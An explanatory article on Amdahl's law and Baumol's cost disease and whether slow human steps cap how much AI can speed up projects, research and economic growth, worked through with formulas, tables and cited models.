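# Do Slow Human Steps Cap How Much AI Can Speed Things Up?

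## What do Amdahl's law and Baumol's cost disease say?

Amdahl's law and Baumol's cost disease are ideas from the 1960s about uneven improvement. Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, describes a job in which one part gets faster while the rest keeps its old pace. Baumol's cost disease, from economics, describes an economy in which some industries produce more per worker every year while others hardly change. Writers have since used both to argue against forecasts of very fast AI progress and against scenarios in which an AI system quickly gains power. Their argument is roughly that people have to do some steps of most large projects, and that these steps happen at human speed and one after another, so an AI that did everything else instantly would still have to wait for them.

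Amdahl's law is about elapsed time and Baumol's cost disease is about labour and its cost, so how much the argument proves depends on which one a writer means.

### Time and sequence

Suppose a baker mixes bread dough for 15 minutes, lets it rise for 90, and bakes it for 35. Rising is a *serial step* because it can't start until the mixing is done, and the baking can't start until the dough has risen. The oven takes 20 minutes to heat, but it can heat while the dough rises, so a faster-heating oven would save no time. The longest chain of serial steps in a project is its *critical path*, which sets the shortest time the project can take. For the bread, that is 15 + 90 + 35 = 140 minutes.

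*Latency* is how long one process takes from start to finish, here 140 minutes. *Throughput* is how many processes finish per unit of time. With a bigger bowl and oven, a baker might make twenty loaves in the same 140 minutes. Throughput would be twenty times higher, but someone who orders a loaf at nine o'clock would still get it at twenty past eleven because latency hasn't changed.

If the baker's mixer and oven worked instantly, the dough would still take 90 minutes to rise, so the whole job would go only about 1.6 times as fast.

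### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, who designed IBM's System/360 computers, made the same point about parallel computing, in which many processors work at once on pieces of one computation. Amdahl (1967) was responding to claims, made for over a decade, that the single computer had reached its limits and that real advances would come from connecting many. He reported that about 40% of the instructions computers executed in production runs went on what he called data management housekeeping, a share that had barely changed in ten years. This housekeeping appeared to be inherently sequential, so it could not be split among extra processors. He thought engineers might halve it in a machine dedicated to a single purpose, but that cutting it to a third was highly improbable.

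Halving the 40% leaves a fifth of the work sequential, so the whole can run at most five times as fast. Dividing it by three leaves about 13%, so the limit is seven and a half times. Amdahl concluded that the limit was five to seven times.

Amdahl also argued that real physical problems have irregular boundaries and uneven interiors, which a grid of processors working in lockstep handles poorly. He estimated the loss at a factor of roughly three to ten compared with a simplified version of the same problem. He concluded that effort spent on parallel speed was wasted unless sequential speed improved by nearly as much.

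The 1967 paper contains no equations. According to HPCwire's *Gene Amdahl* (2015), a tribute by a friend and colleague, the formula appeared on the slides of his talk, and Willis Ware attached the name "Amdahl's law" to it in a RAND report three years later. In its modern notation it reads:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

- *S* is the overall speedup, the old running time divided by the new one.
- *p* is the fraction of the old running time that went on the part that gets faster.
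- *s* is the factor by which that part gets faster.

If the old running time is 1, the part that does not improve takes 1 − p both before and after the change. The improved part took p and now takes p/s. The new running time is therefore (1 − p) + p/s, and S is 1 divided by that sum. As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p), which it cannot exceed however large s becomes.

In a standard example, which Saylor Academy uses in its teaching material, p is 95%. A program takes 20 hours to run on one processor. Many processors could share 19 hours of that work, but not the remaining hour.

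| Speedup of the shareable part (s) | New running time | Overall speedup (S) | Share of the new time that the sequential hour takes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 hours | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 2.9 hours | 6.9 | 34% |
| 100 | 1.19 hours | 16.8 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 1.02 hours | 19.6 | 98% |
| without limit | 1 hour | 20 | 100% |

The first tenfold improvement saves about 17 hours, the second about an hour and 43 minutes, and the third about ten minutes. By then the sequential hour, which was a small part of the original run, takes up almost all of the running time.

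In 1967 Amdahl argued against the ILLIAC IV, a machine with a planned 256 processors, which Daniel Slotnick defended in a conference debate with him. From his experience with the System/360, Amdahl guessed that the operating system would take up 25 to 45% of the processor cycles. According to HPCwire, he concluded that a version with 64 processors would run only two to four times as fast as one processor. If his guess is right, the formula gives about the same range. With s at 64, the speedup is 3.8 for a sequential fraction of 25% and 2.2 for one of 45%.

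The algebra of Amdahl's law is exact for any job whose contents stay the same, but the value of p is an empirical estimate. Amdahl based his on the machines he knew, and he later said that he had never meant the argument to cover systems in which each processor has its own memory and follows its own instructions. The assumption that the job stays the same is also open to question. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people with bigger machines run bigger problems.

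The formula also tends to overestimate the speedup because it leaves out coordination overhead. Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing one memory would need about 2.2 times the hardware of one and deliver about 1.8 times the performance, since each would sometimes have to wait while the other used the memory. Real speedups can fall well short of 1/(1 − p) even when nearly all of the work can be shared.

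### Baumol's cost disease

In *Performing Arts* (1966), the Princeton economists William Baumol and William Bowen traced the constant financial pressure on theatres, orchestras and opera companies to the technology of live performance. Output per hour of work in the American economy had risen by about 2% a year for half a century. A car maker that raises wages can recover some or all of the money by making more cars per hour. An orchestra cannot do this, because "the end product is the labor of the performer".

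Their famous example is a string quartet. In a passage from the book quoted in New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)*, they observe that people have found ways to build a car with less labour, but nobody has got a live performance of a 45-minute Schubert quartet much below three hours of human effort (four players at 45 minutes each). The performance takes as much labour as it did in Schubert's day, but that labour now costs more. Inside the Arts' *Baumol Effect Is A Blessing, Not A Disease* quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok's calculation for a Beethoven quartet that takes 2.66 hours of labour. Those hours cost about $3 at the average wage of 1826, which he gives as $1.14 an hour, and about $70 at a wage of $26.44.

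Violinists' pay rises even if they produce no more than they used to, because they could do other work. If orchestras still paid the wages of 1826, musicians would leave for better-paid jobs, and fewer young people would train to replace them. Pay in the slow industries therefore has to follow pay elsewhere, at least roughly and in the long run.

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, turned this into a model of a whole economy. It has a slow sector, where output per worker never changes, and a fast sector, where output per worker grows at a steady rate r:

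Y₁ = aL₁ (slow sector)

Y₂ = bL₂e^(rt) (fast sector)

Output per unit of labour, Y/L, stays at a in the slow sector and grows as be^(rt) in the fast sector, where a and b are constants, t is time and r is the growth rate of productivity in the fast sector. Labour is the only cost, and both sectors pay the same wage, which also rises at the rate r. In the fast sector, rising output per worker offsets the rising wage, so the cost of making one unit stays flat. In the slow sector, output per worker doesn't rise, so the cost of a unit rises at the rate r indefinitely. The ratio of slow-sector to fast-sector unit cost is (b/a)e^(rt), which doubles about every 35 years if r is 2% a year. The wage cancels out of this ratio, so the result holds however fast wages rise, as long as they rise together in both sectors.

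What happens next depends on the buyers. If they spend a constant proportion of their money on each sector, they buy less and less of the slow sector's output relative to the other's, and in the end it may all but vanish. Baumol thought that something like this had already happened to stately homes and hand-worked furniture. But people may go on wanting the slow product despite its price, as he believed they did with higher education, or governments may pay to keep it going. Suppose, then, that the two outputs stay in a fixed proportion. Each year the fast sector needs fewer workers to keep up its side, and the spare workers move into the slow sector. The ratio of slow-sector to fast-sector workers becomes Ke^(rt), where K is the ratio at the start, and with a labour force of constant size the economy as a whole grows at the rate

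r / (1 + Ke^(rt))

which falls towards zero. Zero is the slow sector's own rate of productivity growth in this model. If the slow sector improved a little each year, growth per worker would sink towards that small rate instead.

If the workforce starts out evenly split between the two sectors and r is 2%, the economy grows at 1% in the first year. After 35 years, two thirds of the workers are in the slow sector and growth is down to about 0.7%. After a century, the slow sector employs 88% of them and growth is about 0.24%, even though productivity in the fast sector has grown at 2% a year throughout.

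Despite the word "disease", nobody in the model gets poorer. The quartet has become more expensive only relative to goods that now take far less work to make, and the labour saved on those goods can go to quartets. Baumol later gave an extreme example, described by New Music USA, in which a week's work supplies everything except the arts for a year, leaving people the other 51 weeks for the arts. He also called the difference between the sectors a matter of degree, and noted that the jet airplane had raised the productivity of a professor who flies from New York to California to give a lecture.

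### Clock time and labour

If the two outputs stay in fixed proportion, Baumol's equations give Amdahl's formula. The economy's output at time t, divided by its output at the start, is 1/((1 − p) + p/s), where p is now the fraction of workers who began in the fast sector and s is e^(rt), the factor by which that sector's productivity has grown. In the example above, half of the workers began in the slow sector, so total output can never more than double. This similarity is probably much of the reason people mention the two ideas together.

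However, p is a share of the elapsed time of one fixed job for Amdahl, and a share of an economy's labour for Baumol. A step can be large by one measure and small by the other. The dough's rising takes 90 of the loaf's 140 minutes but almost none of the baker's effort, so yeast that worked instantly would make the loaf much faster to produce but do little to reduce the wage bill. Similarly, a form that waits two weeks in an office before someone spends five minutes signing it adds a long delay but little labour.

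The remedies also differ. Hiring more people can relieve a shortage in Baumol's slow sector. A city that wants twice as many concerts can hire twice as many quartets, which is expensive, but each concert takes no longer and the concerts can run at the same time. Baumol's cost disease slows the growth of total output, not any single process, and only as long as people insist that the slow sector's output keep pace with everything else. Neither hiring more people nor buying less of the slow product helps with a serial step, such as letting dough rise. A second baker doesn't make the dough rise sooner, and a customer can't choose less rising and more baking.

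Both effects can show up in a single concert. *Baumol's common cold* compares Mozart's six-day journey from Vienna to Frankfurt for a performance in 1790 with the same trip today, which takes six hours including the time at and around the airports. If a half-hour quartet follows each journey, the total time falls from about 144.5 hours to 6.5, a speedup of 22, and by Amdahl's law the playing time barely limits that speedup. Yet the four musicians still put in two hours of labour between them, as they would have in 1790, and that labour costs far more now.

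## How does one slow human step cap the speed of a whole process?

The playing time barely limited the musicians' speedup because it was such a small part of the original six days. People who apply Amdahl's law to AI believe that human steps take up much more of most large projects. Their argument has four premises:

1. People must do some of the steps. A law might reserve an approval for a judge, or a company might let only its directors commit its money. Critics of this premise reply that organisations can take humans out of the loop, so that the process no longer stops for a person to decide, check or approve something.
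2. Those steps run at human speed. A committee reads and argues at the same pace however fast its software is. AI could still shorten a step that a person has to do, for example by boiling a long file down to the two pages that matter.
3. The other steps have to wait for the human ones. Critics reply that many AI copies can work at once, so some could get on with other parts of the project, or prepare for each answer a person might give, while that person is still deciding.
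4. The process keeps its shape, with the same steps in the same order and the same amount of work in each. The reply about many copies bears on this premise too, because a team with almost unlimited AI labour might do far more of the fast work in order to do less of the slow work.

If all four premises are true, the process takes at least as long as its human steps. *Agentic Software* (2026) makes this criticism of companies that use AI only to help engineers write code faster. Engineers still make the design decisions and handle integration testing and deployment, so a new feature can't arrive faster than people can communicate and coordinate.

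### A 100-day project

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and 20 of those days are spent on steps that people must do. AI can do the other 80 days of work, but not at the same time as the human steps. If AI does that work 10 times as fast, it takes 8 days and the whole project takes 28, a speedup of about 3.6. If AI is 1,000 times as fast, the project takes about 20.1 days, a speedup of almost 5. However fast the AI is, the speedup can't exceed 5, because the human steps still take 20 days.

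The *human share* is the fraction of a process's original time on the critical path spent on steps people must do. Here it is 20%. The *speedup ceiling* is the total speedup if every other step took no time, which equals one divided by the human share.

| Human share | Human time in a 100-day project | Speedup if AI is 10 times as fast | Speedup if AI is 1,000 times as fast | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
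| 50% | 50 days | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 20 days | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 10% | 10 days | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 1 day | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.05% | 1 hour 12 minutes | 10.0 | 667 | 2,000 |

With a human share of 20%, AI that is 4 times as fast gets the project halfway to its ceiling, and AI that is 36 times as fast gets it nine tenths of the way. With a human share of 0.05%, AI has to be about 2,000 times as fast just to get halfway. A small human share therefore matters a great deal for forecasts of extreme speed but hardly at all for moderately fast AI. A process can go 2,000 times as fast only if people account for no more than 72 minutes of every 100 days it used to take. Newman has used this argument against one forecast of extreme speed, the AI 2027 scenario.

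### Several steps at different speeds

Real projects have more than two kinds of step, and AI may speed up each by a different amount. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) gives the general formula:

S = 1 / (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + …) = 1 / Σ(fᵢ/sᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the fraction of the original time that step i took, and sᵢ is the factor by which that step gets faster. Amdahl's formula is the case with two steps, one of which doesn't get faster (s = 1).

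The human step can also speed up, by its own factor s. If people finish their 20 days of work in 10, the human term falls from 0.2 to 0.2/2 = 0.1 and the ceiling on the overall speedup doubles from 5 to 10. Once AI is 1,000 times as fast as before, making it another ten times faster would save less than two hours, whereas halving the human step would save ten days.

A human step can also get slower. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton found that the average time to review a piece of code rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days as developers used AI to write more of it. If the 20 human days grew by the same proportion, the ceiling on the overall speedup would fall from 5 times to about 3.4 times.

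Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, assumes for illustration that writing the code that describes a circuit takes a fifth of the time needed for a chip design change. An AI system that writes this code 20 times as fast would cut the total from 100 units of time to 81, making the whole change only 1.235 times as fast. Even if the AI wrote the code instantly, the change would be only 1.25 times as fast.

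The ceiling of 1.25 comes from all the slow steps, not just those that people must do. In a fuller version of the example, the 80 slow units consist of 70 for checking the design and 10 for coordination and review. If engineers could safely reuse three quarters of their earlier checks, and the record-keeping this required took 4 units, the total would fall to 32.5 units, a speedup of about 3.1. If software did all the writing and checking instantly, only the 10 units of coordination and review would remain, and the ceiling would be 10. Counting steps that AI has not yet sped up as steps that people must do therefore makes the ceiling too low.

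Some steps are slow whoever does them. Wang also imagines a custom chip taken all the way to a tested device, and assumes these figures:

| Stage | Share of original time | Times as fast with AI | Share of original time it now takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying and writing the design | 15% | 4 | 3.75% |
| Verifying and debugging it | 35% | 2 | 17.5% |
| Integration and physical checks | 20% | 1.25 | 16% |
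| Manufacturing | 20% | 1.03 | 19.4% |
| Testing the manufactured chip | 10% | 1.2 | 8.3% |
| Extra record-keeping | none | not applicable | 3% |

The right-hand column adds up to 68%, so the project goes about 1.5 times as fast. If the design and its verification took no time at all, the project would still go only about 2.1 times as fast, mainly because of the physical checks and the factory.

### What counts towards the human share

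The human share has to be measured as a share of time on the critical path. Suppose the 100-day project consists of 200 tasks and 2,000 hours of work, and people must do only two of the tasks, both approvals. Each approval requires two hours of reading but takes ten days because the committee has to find a date to meet. The two approvals take 20 of the 100 days, so the ceiling is 5. Measuring the human share by number of tasks would give 1% and a ceiling of 100, and measuring it by hours of work would give 0.2% and a ceiling of 500.

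Counting hours of effort can also make the human share look too large. If people spend hundreds of hours on a training manual while the rest of the project goes ahead, and finish it before anyone needs it, those hours don't delay the project. If two reviewers spend the same five days on a document, the review takes five days, not ten.

The critical path can also change as AI gets faster. Suppose a project has 80 days of work that AI can take over, followed by 20 days of human approvals. During the 80 days, lawyers also spend 30 days agreeing a contract, which must be finished before the approvals can start. At first the lawyers delay nothing, so the human share is 20% and the ceiling appears to be a fivefold speedup. But once AI does its part more than about 2.7 times as fast, it finishes before the lawyers do. The project can then never take less than 30 + 20 = 50 days, so the true ceiling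 is a twofold speedup. A safer way to calculate the ceiling is to divide the original elapsed time by the length of the longest chain made up only of human steps.

Wang makes a related point about chip design, where writing code faster may save no time if finished code already had to wait for a review slot. To measure how much time AI saves, researchers would need to know when each task started and finished and which tasks depended on it.

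### Why the human share is hard to know in advance

Estimates of the ceiling often start from a guess. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, suggests that AI could address perhaps 30% of what holds back commercial aviation, which gives a speedup of about 1.4 even with perfect AI. The rest includes building prototypes, running thousands of hours of physical tests, convincing regulators, retraining pilots and replacing fleets. Duraisamy calls the analysis simplistic but rules out a tenfold speedup under any circumstances. That claim depends less on the 30% guess than the 1.4 figure does, since AI would have to remove at least 90% of the time for it to be wrong.

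Measurements of how people spend their time seem like a better basis for estimating the cap. In a 2016 study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, observers timed 57 American physicians for 430 hours and found that they spent 27% of the day face to face with patients and 49% on health records and desk work. If only the time with patients has to stay human, the whole day's work can be done at most about 3.7 times as fast.

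But the observers recorded how long doctors spent with patients, not how long they needed to. The ceiling is too low if some of that time was customary rather than medically necessary, and too high if doctors also have to read some of the records themselves. It also depends on what counts as the human part. In one study of surgical wards, nurses spent between 40% and 56% of their shift on direct care but only 31% at the bedside, so the ceiling could be anything from 1.8 to 3.2.

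These are also shares of a worker's day, so at best they limit how many patients a hospital can treat, not how soon it treats any one patient.

A law can require a human step without fixing how long it takes. If a radiologist must sign every report, that step could take a few seconds or half an hour, depending on whether the radiologist looks at the scan again. Since the 1970s, economists have had methods for comparing organisations to find which gets a given result from the fewest inputs. Applied to human time, these methods could show the least time any hospital or company now spends on the work, although the work itself might require less.

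The human share can also depend on whether institutions change. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) puts the maximum speedup at about 100 times for cognitive research tasks and about 25 times for physical ones. The figure of 100 covers journal submission and peer review only if journals and reviewers adapt. If a project's time is split evenly between cognitive and physical tasks, the general formula gives a speedup of 40 with those maximums. If peer review takes a twentieth of the original time and gets no faster, and the rest is still evenly split, the speedup falls to about 14.

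### Does more AI work need more human work?

The human share can fall if a project grows. Gustafson objected to Amdahl's law because people with faster machines take on bigger problems, and *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) rewrites Gustafson's formula in Amdahl's form, with the share of work that can be sped up growing with the machine. Suppose the team with the 100-day project gets AI that is ten times as fast but keeps to its old schedule of 20 days of human work and 80 days of AI work. In those 80 days, AI does what used to be 800 days of work. The enlarged project would have taken 820 days with the old methods, so the team is working 8.2 times as fast, and human work makes up only 2.4% of those 820 days. The team still waits 100 days for the result, and it gets this gain only if the extra AI work needs no extra human work.

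Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that it usually does need more. The paper describes a task as a series of E decisions. For a fraction ν (the Greek letter nu) of them, the AI can't predict what the person wants, so the person has to spell it out. Liang calls these decisions novel. People also have to check the results, correct mistakes and divide the task into pieces, and each of these takes an amount of effort proportional to E. Total human effort is then

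H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where the three c's are the costs per decision of checking, correcting and dividing up the work. A better AI makes the sum in the brackets smaller, but twice the task still takes twice the human effort. In this model, human effort stops growing with the task only if all four terms are zero.

Liang, who wrote the paper with the help of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, also simulated tasks with between 10 and 5,000 decisions. In every set-up, human effort grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of decisions. The simulations are not evidence about real work, and Liang notes that they do not prove the model. One can get the same results by hand. In one set-up, 30% of the decisions were novel and took one unit of effort each to specify, checking took 0.05 units per decision, and correcting an error took 2 units. The AI failed on 70% of novel decisions and 5%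 of routine ones, so it made an average of 0.245 errors per decision. Human effort per decision should be 0.3 + 0.05 + 0.49 = 0.84 units, and the simulation gave 0.841.

The model rests on five assumptions, and Liang considers what would happen if each were false:

- Decisions are roughly independent, and each needs a small amount of instruction. If one general instruction settles many smaller decisions, people have much less to specify, though Liang expects the total to grow almost as fast as the task.
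- Each decision is either novel or routine, and the novel fraction stays constant. In practice an AI might guess some novel decisions correctly, which would reduce human effort but leave it proportional to the task.
- Checking takes effort in proportion to the amount of output. Automated tests or mathematical proofs could break this link, as they already do for some code.
- People know what they want before the work starts. If they find out only by reacting to partial results, they have to be more involved. An AI that pursued its own goals would need no instructions, and Liang leaves that case out of the model.
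- The AI does not learn during a task. If it did, the effort of instructing it might grow only with the logarithm of the task's size. Liang thinks this is the likeliest way for the framework to fail.

Even if human effort grows in proportion to the task, the proportion can become very small. Liang also supposes that a person checks an AI's work often enough to keep the chance of no errors between checks at 80% or more. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the person has to check every 4 steps, or 250 times in a 1,000-step task. At 99% the number of checks falls to about 45, and at 99.9% to about 4. Liang expects slow progress here because each additional nine of reliability takes engineers about as much work as the last, but by Liang's formula each one also cuts the number of checks roughly tenfold.

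Liang compares ν to the sequential part of Amdahl's formula, but H measures effort, which a team can share. In a second model, a team divides the human work but loses time to coordination, and that loss increases with the size of the team and the amount of AI output it has to combine. For a task of 5,000 decisions, the fastest team without AI has 100 people and takes 100 units of time. With AI that is ten times as productive, the fastest team has about 18 people and takes 55 units, a speedup of only 1.8. If more AI output did not make coordination harder, the model would give a speedup of about 3.2. Liang chose the values for work and coordination time rather than measuring them.

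The paper's team model assumes that people can divide human work freely. Elsewhere in the paper, Liang argues that insights have to come one after another because each depends on the last, so extra thinkers don't help. Only sequential work like this sets a fixed minimum on how long the whole process takes.

Liang uses this formula to explain a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. If 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% is a chain of insights, the maximum speedup is 10 times, so a century of progress takes at least ten years. To get there in five years, the chain could make up no more than 5% of the work. Liang only supposes the 90:10 split, and with a 99:1 split the same formula would allow a century of progress in one year.

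## How tightly do slow tasks hold back a whole economy?

Slow human tasks may hold back an economy less than they hold back a single project, because an economy can change its mix of work, while a project with fixed steps can't avoid the slow ones. If AI makes software almost free, firms can use more of it in place of other things, and the people who used to write it can take other jobs. How much less the economy is held back depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (the Greek letter sigma), which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another.

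### The task model

Economists who study automation often treat output as the result of many tasks, such as tilling soil, checking invoices or negotiating contracts. People or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper.

σ describes what firms do when one task becomes cheaper than the rest. Suppose its relative price falls by 10%. If σ is 0, firms go on using all tasks in fixed proportions, just as a car needs four wheels however cheap wheels become. If σ is 0.3, they use about 3% more of the cheaper task relative to the others, so it takes up a smaller share of their spending than before. If σ is 1, they use about 11% more and its share of spending stays the same. Above 1, its share grows.

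In symbols, total output is

Y = (w₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + w₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

- *Y* is total output, as a multiple of what it was at the start.
- *Yᵢ* is the amount of task i, also as a multiple of its starting amount.
- *wᵢ* is the share of total spending that went on task i at the start.

When σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative. As the amount of one task grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero, but the terms for the other tasks don't change, so Y stays finite. A task is a *weak link* if it limits the total in this way and more of the other tasks can't make up for it.

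If two tasks each account for half of spending and σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1 and output is Y = 1/(0.5/Y₁ + 0.5/Y₂). Ten times as much of one task multiplies output by 1.8, and an unlimited amount doubles it. This is Amdahl's formula with shares of spending in place of shares of time. If σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = Y₁^0.5 × Y₂^0.5. Ten times as much of one task then multiplies output by 3.2, and output has no upper limit.

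In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this kind of model to AI and concluded that whatever is essential and hard to improve can hold back growth, even if everything else improves very fast. This is Baumol's cost disease applied to tasks instead of industries. The tasks that machines do well become cheap, and further improvements in them add less and less to output. According to Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the 2019 paper also allows for explosive growth, but only if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

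### A ceiling on research capacity

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the task model to AI research. A fixed number of human researchers, L, works alongside AI systems that can do a share α (alpha) of the research tasks. Even with unlimited computing power to run those systems, the amount of research they can all do together in a given time can't exceed

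L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Suppose 100 researchers spread their time evenly over ten equally large tasks, and AI takes over nine of them. All 100 can now work on the tenth, which gets ten times as much labour. If σ is 0, research needs all ten tasks in fixed proportions, so total research output rises tenfold. The formula reduces to L/(1 − α), which is the speedup ceiling from Amdahl's law, with 1 − α as the human share. If σ is above 0, the abundant output of the other nine tasks can partly substitute for the tenth, and the ceiling is higher.

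Computing power is never unlimited, so Tadepalli also gives a formula for a limited amount. If the AI systems supply as much research labour as X people would, and that is enough to keep all the human researchers on the human tasks, capacity is

(α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The table applies both formulas to the case where AI can do 90% of the tasks. Capacity is given as a multiple of L.

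| σ | AI labour worth 100 people per human researcher | AI labour worth 1,000 people per human researcher | Ceiling with unlimited computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 93 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 81 | 494 | 100,000 |

If σ is low, a modest amount of AI labour reaches the ceiling, and adding more does nothing. If σ is 0.8, the ceiling is so high that it hardly matters, because capacity can never exceed the sum of human and AI labour. If σ is one or more, there is no such ceiling.

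The formula limits how much work researchers can do in a given time, but it doesn't set a minimum time for each task. It assumes that the 100 researchers can divide the tenth task among themselves without losing efficiency, which they couldn't do if it were a two-month trial or a decision by one committee. Tadepalli allows for some waste elsewhere in the model by making the pace of progress rise with research capacity raised to a power λ (lambda) of at most one. If λ were 0.5, ten times the capacity would make progress only about 3.2 times as fast.

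Tadepalli uses the ceiling to ask whether a software intelligence explosion is possible, meaning that AI research could keep accelerating with no extra researchers or chips. The share of tasks that AI can do has to rise fast enough, or the human tasks hold everything back. AI also has to get more research out of each unit of computing power, or a fixed stock of chips gets spread too thinly over the newly automated tasks. These conditions are met if doubling all the research effort so far more than doubles both the human ceiling and the efficiency of AI. With σ at 0.61, Tadepalli estimates that such a doubling raises the ceiling about elevenfold and efficiency about 2.1 times.

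These estimates are very uncertain. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, including 0 to 0.83 for σ. The human ceiling rose fast enough in 85% of draws, and efficiency rose fast enough in 56%. Both did so in 49% of draws, but Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion. Knowing σ exactly would remove only about 2% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 45% for knowing the rate of efficiency progress.

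On these figures, human tasks are not the most likely obstacle to an explosion. But this result depends on how Tadepalli estimates the share of tasks that AI can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that an AI completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task below some cutoff length and none above it. Given the spread of lengths among METR's test tasks, each doubling of the cutoff automates about 60% of the work still left to people. A five-minute approval that a company reserves for its research director would therefore count as automated long ago. The estimate leaves out work that AI is able to do but that somebody requires a person to do.

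### If one kind of work became free

Charles Jones has used the same reasoning to argue that very good AI might add surprisingly little to the economy at first. In his essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that people have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as they did in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. Weak links therefore delay the gains from AI, though Jones thinks they may speed up the harm.

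In a talk of the same name in May 2026, Jones said that infinite software would make the United States just 2% richer, because software is 2% of GDP (the value of everything the country produces in a year). That rule holds only for one value of σ. In the formula that Jones uses with Christopher Tonetti, a fellow economist at Stanford, making a kind of work free multiplies output by

(1/(1 − c))^(σ/(1−σ))

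where c is the share of GDP that the work accounted for beforehand. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the gain from free software is indeed about 2%. Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 in slides they presented in January 2026, but had changed it to 0.3 by the March version of their paper.

The same formula applies to a much larger change. About two thirds of GDP goes to labour. Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer.

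| σ | Gain in GDP from free software (c = 2%) | Gain in GDP from free cognitive work (c = one third) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

If σ is 1, the gain has no limit but could still arrive slowly. Doubling GDP through software alone would take about a quadrillion times as much software, while doubling it through cognitive work alone would take only eight times as much cognitive work. The gains in the table also happen only once. A 50% increase spread over ten years would add about four percentage points to annual growth during those years only.

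These figures are probably too low, because the calculation holds the amount of every other task fixed. If AI did all the cognitive work, the people who used to do it would look for other jobs. If they doubled the labour available for the remaining human tasks and were as good at them as the people already there, the gain in GDP with σ at 0.3 would be 48% instead of 19%. But retraining half the workforce would take years, and many accountants would not become good electricians, so the true figure might lie between 19% and 48%.

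A calculation that also keeps the old mix of work understates the gain, because people do relatively more of the tasks that have become faster. Suppose a scientist spends half her time writing simulations and half in the laboratory, and AI lets her write simulations ten times as fast. If she can't replace any experiments with simulations, and so needs the two in fixed proportions, Amdahl's law applies and she gets 1.8 times as much done. If σ is 0.5, she does better to run nearly five times as many simulations as before and one and a half times as many experiments, which makes her 2.3 times as productive. If σ is 1, she is 3.2 times as productive.

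The objection about workers changing jobs applies to the one-off calculation in the table but not to Jones and Tonetti's growth projections. Those come from their full model, in which people move to the tasks that machines haven't taken over.

### Past automation and projected growth

To make those projections, Jones and Tonetti first estimated how much automation had contributed to past growth. They used official data on output, labour and capital for American private business from 1950 to 2023, and for five industries, including farming, car making and computers, over shorter periods. They also needed to know what share of tasks machines did in each decade, which no official source records. So they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one, a method they call "heroic".

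By this measure, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

As with the ceiling on research capacity, people concentrate on fewer tasks as machines take over the rest. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining tasks each year, this concentration raises what an hour of labour contributes to output by x/(1 − σ) a year. With x at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, that is 2.4%. Jones and Tonetti found an increase of 2.3% in the data, so automation could account for all of it, even if people got almost no better at the tasks they kept. They estimate that machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs.

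They then calculated what would have happened if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950 but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. Growth in total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain, would have been at least 87% lower. Better machines add little once the tasks they do are cheap, so growth depended on automating new tasks.

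These findings rely heavily on ChatGPT's judgement. If the true rate of automation were half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum advantage of machines over people would shrink from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

The evidence on σ is better, but indirect. Jones and Tonetti cite studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital, which put that elasticity between 0.3 and 0.7, and they argue that σ for tasks must be lower still. They also show that computers' share of income fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even as computing power multiplied, as one would expect if σ is below one. But both kinds of evidence come from machines that did a narrower range of work than AI does. Tadepalli reports that other models of growth with AI use values from 0.5 to 0.67. If AI can do 90% of tasks, the ceiling is 27 times the capacity of people alone with a σ of 0.3, and more than 1,000 times with a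 σ of 0.67.

For the future, Jones and Tonetti assume that automation leads to new ideas, which in turn lead to more automation, so growth speeds up. They simulate two cases, both with σ at 0.3:

- AI continues the historical pattern of private business. Annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been with steady growth.
- Machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

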